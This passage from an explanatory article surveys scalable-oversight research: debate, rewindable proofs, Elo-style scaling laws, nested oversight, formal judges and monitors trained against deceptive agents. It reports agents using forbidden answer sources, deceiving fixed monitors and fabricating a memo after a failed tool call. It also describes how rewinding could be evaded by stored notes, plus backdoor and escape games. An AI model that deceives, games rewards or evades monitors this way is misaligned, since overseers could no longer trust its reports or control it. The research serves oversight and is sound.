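In the RSA example, the estimator could assign each statement about a 50% chance of being true. To beat this estimate, the prover would have to identify which statement is more likely to be true, and it can't do this either. A prover therefore gains nothing by making an argument with a flaw that it can't locate itself.

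The drawback is that an honest prover's conclusion can look doubtful even when every estimate is nearly right, as happens when an argument has 100 true steps and the estimator gives each one a 99% probability. The guarantee therefore covers only stable arguments, where small errors in the estimates don't change the answer. This is close to Barnes and Christiano's condition that an argument be robust. The scheme also still needs two AIs, one of them honest.

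### Debate in practice

Researchers first tested debate with modern language models in 2023 and 2024, usually against consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reviews these trials. Michael and colleagues introduced the comparison in 2023 and found that debate did better. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that judges agreed with stronger consultants more often and so became less accurate. The same year, Arnesen and colleagues trained models to debate and found that the hardest method for debate to beat was having two consultants argue for opposite answers without replying to each other. This suggests that some of debate's benefit came from hearing both sides.

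In these trials, the consultant was wrong half the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would score 50%. A real AI is usually right, so a real overseer would be tempted to always agree with it, which is easy and scores well. Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, let the consultant choose which answer to defend. They found this arrangement hard to beat reliably, as did Recchia and colleagues.

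To study the temptation, Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people online and gave them hard questions with two possible answers. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, got 75% of these questions right, and the participants knew it was usually but not always right. Everyone could question the model freely before answering, and half first read its arguments for both answers.

Reading both arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. In a second study, people read long answers from GPT-4 and then researched them online, some with the model's advice on how to check its claims. With or without that advice, they became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

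In a 2022 experiment, people who questioned a model did better than either the people or the model alone, which seemed a good sign for oversight. But a reanalysis found that on factual questions, people were less likely to be right if they went beyond one exchange with the model. They may have answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on the rest. If a person knows 20% of the answers and the model gets 75% of the others right, this strategy scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 80%, without the person catching any of the model's mistakes. The gain shrinks as models learn what previously only people knew.

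This is far from what supporters of debate want. Sam Bowman, then leading such work at Anthropic, said in his talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* that he hoped the human judge would end up fully understanding why an answer is correct.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a September 2026 paper, reports more recent tests that used a weaker model as the questioner. One model answered a question and supported its answer with checkable claims, and the questioner challenged the weakest of them. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science set, and the harder Humanity's Last Exam. The table shows how often the questioner accepted the first answer unchanged.

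| Model answering | Questioner | Question set | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

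On the harder questions, Haiku accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones, so its approval was no evidence that an answer was right. It may have challenged only the claims it partly understood.

The researchers also told Sonnet the right answers to the GPQA questions and instructed it to defend wrong ones. Haiku accepted 6.1% of the wrong answers, or 9.1% when Sonnet also knew that its questioner was a smaller model, a difference that could easily be chance. Haiku accepted these deliberate lies less often than Sonnet's honest mistakes, but the mistakes came from questions Sonnet found hard, whereas the lies covered all 198 questions, including easy ones, so the rates can't be fairly compared.

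### Answers that survive a few errors

None of these trials gives a guarantee, because the questioner asked whatever seemed useful. Chen and colleagues wanted a guarantee like soundness that needs only a single AI and doesn't assume that AI is honest.

Earlier work had shown that this is impossible in general. Suppose an answer depends on a million judgements from a black box, and one wrong judgement would change the answer. To have a 90% chance of finding a single wrong judgement, the verifier would have to check 900,000 of them.

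They therefore considered only *robust* computations, whose result stays the same even if a small fraction of the black-box answers are wrong. For example, if 70% of a million people polled prefer one of two bridge designs, the AI would have to misreport more than 200,000 answers to make the other win. Lying about the result would require many smaller lies, and a few random checks will find one.

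Chen and colleagues think it natural to assume robustness where the black box is human judgement, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that one mistake could reverse isn't worth much. They suggest making a task robust by rephrasing each question or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

That helps with careless mistakes, but it doesn't make every question robust. Suppose a contract has a million clauses and is safe only if every clause is harmless. If five lawyers judge each clause, there are five million judgements, and changing three of them can still hide a dangerous clause. Claims like "This contract has no flaws" remain hard to check.

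### Asking again from a saved state

Random checks also require the AI to settle on its claims before it knows which ones the verifier will check. Otherwise it could tailor each answer to the questions so far, without ever having a complete set of claims. Chen and colleagues make the AI commit to its claims in advance, but their methods require a lot of extra work from the verifier or rely on cryptography.

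In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) describe a method they call a *rewindable interactive proof*. Because the prover is a computer program, the verifier can restore it to a saved state before each question, as Drexler suggested for questioning oracles. The AI then has no memory of the other questions. This is like questioning suspects in separate rooms, except that all the suspects are the same AI. Barnes and Christiano had used saved copies in much the same way to stop debaters from changing their stories.

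For a claim about a robust computation, the method works roughly like this:

1. The AI does the whole computation. It records every step, along with each answer it says the black box gave, and encodes the record so that any change affects many parts of it.
2. The verifier saves the AI's state.
3. The verifier asks for small parts of the encoded record, restoring the saved state before each question, and checks that the recorded steps really lead to the claimed result.
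4. It picks some of the recorded black-box answers at random and puts the same questions to the black box itself.
5. It rejects the claim if anything fails to match.

Because each reply depends only on the saved state and one question, the replies together amount to a record that the AI fixed before the questioning began. If the claimed result is false but the steps are valid, robustness means that more than some fraction ε of the black-box answers must be false. The chance that *t* random checks all miss them is at most

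(1 − ε)<sup>*t*</sup>.

If more than 10% of the claimed answers must be false, 22 checks find a false one at least 90% of the time, because the probability that all of them miss is at most 0.9<sup>22</sup>, or about 9.8%. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on how long the computation is.

| Share of answers that must be false | Checks for a 90% chance of finding one | Checks for a miss rate below 1 in 2 trillion |
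|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7 | about 80 |
| 10% | 22 | about 270 |
| 1% | 230 | about 2,800 |

The guarantee holds even if the AI is dishonest and has unlimited computing power. But "false" here only means different from the black box's answer, so if the black box is a panel of lawyers, the proof repeats any mistakes the panel makes.

### Checking 67 million answers with 80 questions

Guan and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, as a reference to the 2018 debate experiment. Their black box was a classifier that takes six pixels of an image and outputs whether they look like a particular digit. It identifies the right digit from six random pixels only 59.4% of the time. The computation ran the classifier on many random sets of six pixels from one image and took a majority vote.

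The number of sets ranged from 256 (2<sup>8</sup>) to about 67 million (2<sup>26</sup>). The verifier needed a median of about 76 queries to the classifier across this range, and 80 for the largest computation. The number of queries barely changed because the vote was about equally robust at every size. Reversing the result would have required changing around 30% of the classifier's answers (first row of the table).

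The verifier also took less time than the full computation once there were more than about seven million sets, and an eighth as long at the largest size. For small computations, it was much slower than doing the computation, because the proof has a fixed overhead. For the largest computations, the prover took about 60 times as long to produce the proof as to do the computation alone. In a separate test without a black box, rewinding let the prover run about twice as fast as in a leading cryptographic proof system.

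Guan and colleagues acknowledge that their main test was easy. They chose 50 images on which the vote was already fairly robust and picked the pixels at random, whereas a dishonest debater would choose misleading ones. The verifier also didn't need the AI to estimate a simple majority vote, because it could have queried the classifier itself on about 76 random sets of pixels. The proof becomes useful when a computation does something more complicated with the answers or uses some of them to decide what to ask next, and the experiment did neither.

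The guarantee also fails if the AI can store anything outside the state that the verifier restores. An agent with access to a file or an online account could leave itself a note about one question and read it before answering the next. The method suits a model its owner runs in a sealed environment better than an agent working on the open internet. An outside auditor would also need control of the machine, or at least a way to save and restore the model. The experiment did not count the overhead of restoring the state, but copying the state of a large model takes time.

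Robustness is probably the more serious limit for safety. In the electricity example, a rewindable proof could help confirm a statement such as "most districts will have cheaper power under this plan", but it couldn't efficiently confirm that the plan contains no deliberate weakness, because such a weakness could depend on a single switch.

### One person questioning one model

The verifier in these proofs is a program that never makes a mistake. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* also analyzes what happens when the verifier is a person, who may misread a table or get tired. Its analysis doesn't require rewinding.

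In its main example, a model writes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. Before the conversation starts, the organiser lists everything that must be true, such as that Lee's keynote and Lee's panel don't overlap. In each round she picks an item from the list at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. She rejects the schedule if any check fails. Persuasive wording doesn't affect the checks, because the model can't change the list or the records.

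If there are *J* items and one is false, a random check picks it with probability 1/*J*. Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check done correctly, here 1 − 1/*J*, and let *c* be the lowest chance that the organiser does a check correctly. In the worst case, a mistaken check always passes, so a false claim passes a round with probability at most

*q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

The organiser keeps an evidence score that starts at 1 and multiplies it by 1/*q̄* after every passed check. To keep her chance of accepting a false claim to at most 5%, she accepts the schedule only once the score reaches 1/0.05 = 20. The paper proves that this limit holds however the model adapts its answers.

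Besides asking random questions, she can follow up on anything that looks suspicious, provided that each round has a fixed chance of a random check and she counts only that chance when scoring the evidence. Questions that only help her understand the schedule don't count.

Long lists require many checks. With 100 items and a 90% chance of doing each check correctly, *q̄* is 0.991, and she needs 332 passed checks to reach a score of 20. She would do better to go through the whole list twice, which takes 200 checks. If her chance of getting each check right stays at 90%, she would miss a conflict both times at most 1% of the time.

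More checks also create more chances to reject a true claim. Even if the model always answers well, an organiser with *c* = 0.9 is only guaranteed a 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or 12%, chance of doing 20 checks correctly. Not every mistake would make her reject a good schedule, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a higher chance that she'll accept it.

Short checks work better when each one tests the whole claim. Suppose a model multiplies two large tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, and outputs *C*. Instead of repeating the multiplication, a person can choose a random list of zeros and ones, *r*, and check that *A*(*Br*) equals *Cr*. If *C* is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time. In the paper's example, a person who runs five such checks accepts a wrong answer at most 3.3% of the time and a correct answer at least 91% of the time. Doing the full multiplication by hand with the same total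 effort raises the limit for wrong answers to 6.2%, because a person is more likely to make a mistake during one long calculation.

Those figures come from assumed error rates, not from tests with people. The error rate also has to hold when a model deliberately makes accurate answers confusing, and an average from ordinary volunteers wouldn't show that it does. The guarantee covers only one review of one fixed claim. If the model revises the schedule after every rejection and the organiser restarts the review, each new bad schedule has up to a 5% chance of being accepted. Over 20 independent attempts, the chance of accepting at least one bad schedule could be as high as 64%.

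## How much stronger must the checker be

A conference organiser can check a schedule made by a far more capable model because she can list in advance every requirement the schedule must meet. Nobody can write such a list for most of the work people want to hand over to AI, so researchers have to find out by experiment how large a capability gap an overseer can handle. Several groups have tested this by pairing stronger and weaker models and counting how often the overseer fails.

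### Rating overseers like chess players

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between two players. The overseer tries to catch or stop an opponent, which is usually the more capable model. They rate both players with the Elo system from chess, which turns the difference between two ratings into a chance of winning. If the overseer's rating is *E*<sub>G</sub> and the opponent's is *E*<sub>H</sub>, then

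*P*(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*E*<sub>H</sub> − *E*<sub>G</sub>)/400</sup>).

With equal ratings, each side has a 50% chance of winning. If the overseer leads by 400 points, the exponent is −1 and its chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 0.1) = 10/11, or about 91%, so it still loses about one game in eleven.

Each additional 400 points of lead makes a loss roughly ten times rarer. A player with an 800-point lead loses about one game in 100, and one with a 2,000-point lead loses about one in 100,000. Engels and colleagues want oversight to have numerical safety standards like those in other industries, citing the US limit for aircraft, a fatality rate below one in 100,000 per flight hour.

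These ratings measure skill at one game. For general ability, Engels and colleagues use ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. They expect skill at a game to depend on general ability in three stages. Below some level *g*<sub>1</sub>, a model can't really play, so a little more ability makes no difference. Above a higher level *g*<sub>2</sub>, it already plays as well as anyone can. Between the two plateaus, a model with general rating *g* has the game rating

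*E*(*g*) = *E*<sub>1</sub> + *α*(*g* − *g*<sub>1</sub>),

where *E*<sub>1</sub> is the rating on the lower plateau and *α* is the number of game points that each point of general ability adds. If *α* is 0.5, an overseer with 400 extra points of general ability gains only 200 points in the game. Against an opponent it would otherwise have matched, it wins 76% of the time.

They tested this on a game in which two players take turns adding 1, 2, 3 or 4 to a count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Language models wrote programs to play it. The weakest models' programs were all poor, better models' programs did better, and the best models' programs stopped improving once the models had found the winning strategy. A player who goes first and brings the count to 1, 6, 11 and then 16 beats any opponent, however intelligent. A weak player can therefore be completely safe against a stronger one in the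 right game, but few real oversight tasks are likely to have such a strategy.

### Four games

Engels and colleagues then had 14 models play four games that resemble parts of oversight. Each model got one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent.

| Game | The overseer's task | Effect of more general ability | Estimated success, 400 points weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group | Both sides improved, overseers faster | 13.5% |
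| Debate | Pick the debater who is right | Judges improved, debaters did not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw hidden in a program | Opponents improved much faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping | Overseers improved, opponents hardly did | 9.4% |

The 400 points measure general ability, not skill at the game. The estimates also assume the overseer can oversee its opponent through models of intermediate strength when that improves its chances.

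The 51.7% in Debate is barely above the 50% a judge would score by tossing a coin, so a judge 400 points weaker than the debaters gets almost nothing from listening to them. Debate looks like the best result of the four games, but a player who acted at random would almost never win the other three.

All four figures are extrapolations. The models' general ratings ranged from 1,103 to 1,377, a spread of 274 points. Engels and colleagues fitted lines to the results and extended those lines, assuming that neither side reaches a plateau.

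That assumption matters most in Backdoor Code. The opponent alters a program so that it passes a set of hidden tests but gives a wrong answer to one input the opponent chooses. The overseer reads the code and decides whether someone has tampered with it. Even the strongest opponents won little more than half their games against the weakest overseers. Stronger opponents won more often, but only because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those from weaker models. If that continued, the opponents' line would flatten once nearly all their backdoors worked, and the 10% estimate would be too pessimistic. But a much more capable model might learn to hide its backdoors better, though none of the tested models showed signs of this.

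In Wargames, one model plays an AI at a fictional company and tries to escape, while another plays its monitor. Each submits five actions a month for five simulated months. A third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrates events and decides at the end whether the AI escaped. More capable models were hardly better at escaping, perhaps because they all tried similar strategies. The narrator may also have limited their success, since it can't give credit for a plan it doesn't understand.

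Engels and colleagues recommend looking for forms of oversight in which the overseer has an advantage over an equally capable opponent and gains more than the opponent does from extra ability. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the overseer did gain more from extra ability. But against an opponent 400 points stronger, it still lost most of the time in Mafia and Wargames, and did about as well as guessing in Debate.

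### Vetting stronger models in stages

If one large gap in capability is too much, people could try several small ones. In *nested oversight*, a trusted model vets one slightly stronger than itself. If the stronger model passes, it oversees the next one, and so on up to the model that people want to use. People have to find a trustworthy model only for the first step.

Smaller gaps make each step safer but require more steps, all of which have to succeed. If five steps each work 90% of the time, the probability that all five work is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59%. The best number of steps depends on the game.

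Suppose that each point of general ability adds one point to a model's skill in either role. Let *D* be the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final model, and let *A* be the head start that the game gives an overseer over an equally capable opponent. With *n* equal steps, the chance that all of them succeed is

*P*(*n*) = [1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*D*/*n* − *A*)/400</sup>)]<sup>*n*</sup>.

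For a gap of 800 points, this gives:

| Steps | No head start | 400-point head start | 800-point head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25% | 83% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 33% | 88% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 27% | 87% |

With no head start, the chance of success is 1% with a single step, and extra steps only lower it. With a head start of 400 points, four steps raise the chance of success from 9% to 33%, but at eight steps the accumulated risk outweighs the benefit of smaller gaps.

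Engels and colleagues prove that one step is always best when the game is even or strongly favours the opponent. When the game strongly favours the overseer, the best number of steps for a gap of *D* points approaches *D* × ln(10) / 400, or about one step for every 174 points. For a gap of 800 points the formula gives 4.6, so four or five steps would be best.

In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number of steps rose with the gap, because overseers gained more from extra ability than opponents did. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best over a certain range, but beyond it one step was best because opponents had overtaken overseers of the same ability. Even with the best number of steps, success generally fell as the gap grew. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, the researchers' blog post summarising the work, says the overseer's chance of winning falls towards zero at a gap of about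 1,000 points, except in Debate, where it stays near 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

Engels and colleagues measured single steps and multiplied the results instead of playing the nested games in full. This assumes that the steps are independent. They acknowledge that real steps might not be, and that errors could compound or partly cancel. For example, if every overseer in the sequence had learned from similar data, all of them might have the same blind spot.

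The calculation also treats catching a hostile model and making it trustworthy as a single event. In these games, the opponents misbehave because they are instructed to, and the overseer wins by catching them. Someone would still have to make the caught model trustworthy before it could oversee the next one.

Developers would probably also have to repeat the process for each new generation of models. If it failed only 10% of the time, the chance of seven successes in a row would be 0.9<sup>7</sup>, or 48%.

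### Giving the judge less to judge

An overseer might also cope with a larger gap if its task were easier. In *FORMALJUDGE*, Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a language model breaks the rules for a task into small factual questions, answers those that a program can't answer from the agent's records, and turns the rules into formal logic. A solver, a conventional program that checks logical statements, then decides whether the agent followed all the rules, so the language model never gives an overall verdict.

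In one example, a user asks an agent to book a trip to Paris for at most $800, with the hotel starting on the day the flight arrives. The agent books a flight for $450 that lands on 16 March and a hotel for $300 from 15 March. The solver finds that the $750 total is within the budget but that the hotel starts a day early, so the booking fails the check. A judge that had to weigh everything at once might miss the mismatch in dates.

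The same example also has a mistake in the translation. The user wanted the hotel booking to start on the day of arrival, but the formal rule only requires that it start no earlier. The solver would apply this rule correctly and accept a booking from 17 March, leaving the traveller without a room on the first night. Zhou and colleagues say that most of their system's remaining errors come from the language model, either when it breaks down the user's request or when it reads facts from the record.

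To vary the capability gap, the researchers used four sizes of the Qwen-2.5 language model, with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. Each size judged agents of every size, which made 16 pairings. The agents' tasks depended on reading a file. In some runs the tools worked, and in others the researchers had broken them to see whether the agent would admit that it couldn't read the file or invent an answer. One agent that had failed to open a briefing on media ethics wrote a polished memo about the dilemmas the briefing supposedly contained.

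Ordinary AI judges were right 78% to 85% of the time about the smallest agents but 62% to 71% of the time about the largest. Half of the records were deceptive, so guessing would have scored 50%. Smaller judges did worse than larger ones, and asking a judge to reason step by step didn't reliably help. With formal checking, accuracy stayed between 91% and 96% for every size of agent, and the smallest judge was right more than 90% of the time about the largest agent.

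In the media ethics memo case, the ordinary judge called the agent honest, apparently because the memo was so well written. The formal system needed only three facts: a tool had failed, the agent had given a full answer, and it hadn't mentioned the failure. A larger agent can write a better memo, but that doesn't change those facts.

This is an advantage, but the test was unusually favourable to it. The researchers chose 15 factual questions and a set of logical rules in advance to detect this kind of deception. They also labelled a record deceptive if the tools were broken and the agent gave a full answer without saying so, which is almost exactly what one of the rules checks. The high scores show that a small model can answer simple questions about a large model's work, but not that it could choose the right questions for a form of deception nobody had foreseen.

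The improvement was smaller on a benchmark of everyday tasks such as ordering food and booking travel. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge and the largest Qwen model as the agent, formal checking raised accuracy from 59.3% to 64.2%. The benchmark's correct answers came from leading AI models, including Claude Opus 4.5, so the scores partly measure how well the judge agrees with its own answers.

In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) also found that knowing what to check can matter more than general ability. Nine models looked for replies in which an assistant had given a user someone else's data. In the easiest cases, the leaked value was obviously of the wrong kind, such as a blood group in place of a delivery address. A 20-line program caught all of these, but the models averaged only 60.9%, where guessing would score 50%. In a follow-up test, telling them to check whether the value was of the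 right kind raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%. Xu found no link between a monitor's capability and how much it missed, but a sample of nine models can only rule out a strong link.

Making an overseer more capable doesn't make up for information it lacks. In Xu's hardest cases, the leaked value was as plausible as the user's own, so no monitor, however capable, could tell from one reply which was which. Monitors that predicted how a second run would have gone stayed at chance. Monitors reached 90% when Xu actually ran the request again with other customers' data changed and gave them a rule for comparing the two replies.

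### Monitors that stop learning

The subject models in these experiments did not learn from their overseers. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained agents against a monitor and found that the monitor's ability to keep learning mattered more than its size.

The experiments used three simulated settings. In one, the agent plays a professional who has made a mistake or has an improper aim, and a client asks about it. In another, the agent answers questions by searching, and could cheat by using a forbidden source of correct answers. In the third, it shops online and can access two forbidden tools. The basic reward depends only on the outcome, so cheating raises it. After ordinary training for success, the largest agent, Qwen3-8B, used the forbidden source for nearly every question, up from 0.1% before training.

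Li and colleagues then added a monitor that reads the complete record of the agent's actions and either accuses it of deception, citing evidence, or clears it. A separate model, the verifier, judges whether the record supports the accusation. The agent loses reward for every accusation the verifier upholds. The monitor gains *c* points for a correct accusation, loses *c* for a false accusation or a missed deception, and gets nothing for correctly clearing the agent. Training updates the monitor faster than the agent so that it can catch up with changes in the agent's behavior.

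The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B.

| Monitor during training | Deception in role-play | Use of forbidden source | Use of restricted shopping tools, per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9% | 100% | 1.16 |
| Fixed, gives a verdict | 80.1% | 37.0% | 0.04 |
| Fixed, makes accusations to a verifier | 96.6% | 24.8% | 0.01 |
| Updated, same model as the agent | 7.2% | 0% | 0.00 |
| Updated, weaker model | 5.6% | 0% | 0.00 |

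Under a fixed monitor, deception in the role-play fell at first and then rose sharply, as did cheating in the search task. The monitor caught the obvious cases early on, but eventually the agent produced a deceptive answer that the monitor didn't recognise. Training rewarded that answer, and similar ones became common. The critic of Christiano's scheme had predicted much the same for any overseer with a flaw that an agent could find during training.

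Fixed monitors did nearly eliminate this agent's use of restricted shopping tools, perhaps because a forbidden tool is easier to recognise than a misleading explanation. In the role-play, the deception rate under the second kind of fixed monitor ranged from 22% to 97% across the three agents the researchers trained. The updated monitor kept it below 10% for all three.

The weaker monitor, Qwen2.5-3B, was an older model with 3 billion parameters, and it oversaw a model with 8 billion. It caught less deception during training and usually needed more updates, but the agent ended up about equally honest. The difference between 7.2% and 5.6% is well within the margin of error.

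However, the verifier that ruled on the weaker monitor's accusations was Qwen3-8B, the same model the agent started from. The monitor only had to find evidence and make an argument, and a model as large as the agent decided whether the argument was sound. The experiment shows that the part of an overseer that searches for evidence can be weaker than the subject model, but it doesn't show that the whole overseer can be weaker.

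The method also depends heavily on the verifier. One of its checks was a simple text search to confirm that the evidence quoted in an accusation was in the record. Without this check, the verifier upheld about half of the accusations it should have rejected, and the agents cheated almost every time. When the researchers stopped the verifier from reasoning before it answered, it rejected 87% of the accusations it should have upheld, and the agents again cheated almost every time.

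Li and colleagues prove that an imperfect verifier can still be good enough. A perfect verifier scores every correct report by the monitor at least *c* points above every incorrect one. If the real verifier's scores are off by at most *ε*, a correct report could lose up to *ε* points and an incorrect one could gain up to *ε*, so the correct report still scores higher as long as 2*ε* < *c*. Penalizing the agent heavily enough then makes honesty its best strategy.

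The measured error was below this limit of 0.5*c* for all three models tested as verifiers, although one came close, at 0.485*c*. But these measurements are averages over many cases, while the proof requires the error to be below the limit in every case. A verifier could have a low average error and still be consistently wrong about one kind of deception, and training would favour that kind.

### Beyond the tested range

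The strongest player in the Elo games was a version of ChatGPT-4o from early 2025, and the largest agent that Li and colleagues trained had 8 billion parameters. Lines fitted to models like these can't show whether a superhuman system would follow the same trend. Its skill at deception might reach a plateau, or its rating might jump because it found a strategy that no weaker model had tried, roughly as happens in the counting game when a model works out the winning numbers.

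A single rating also leaves out how the overseer gets its advantage. The overseers in these experiments read text and records, and access to the subject model's internals might let a weaker overseer do better. But Ball and colleagues' theorem implies that a fast filter that has worked on other models may still fail on a new one.

The experiments also simplify deception in ways that make it less realistic. Engels and colleagues instructed their models to deceive, and they acknowledge that training models to deceive would be a better test. The backdoors in their experiments were often obvious to people. A capable system with its own reasons to deceive could behave well in every game people used to estimate its rating, then deceive them in a case that mattered.

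Even with larger models and more realistic games, calculating an overseer's success rate would still require someone to know when it was wrong. Engels and colleagues knew which programs contained backdoors, and Zhou and colleagues knew which tools they had broken. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, a much more capable model than their agents, to judge whether the agents had lied in the role-play, and compared 480 of its judgements with people's. For a system more capable than every available judge, people could still plant faults and count how many the overseer found, but they could not count the faults that the system had introduced itself and nobody had noticed.
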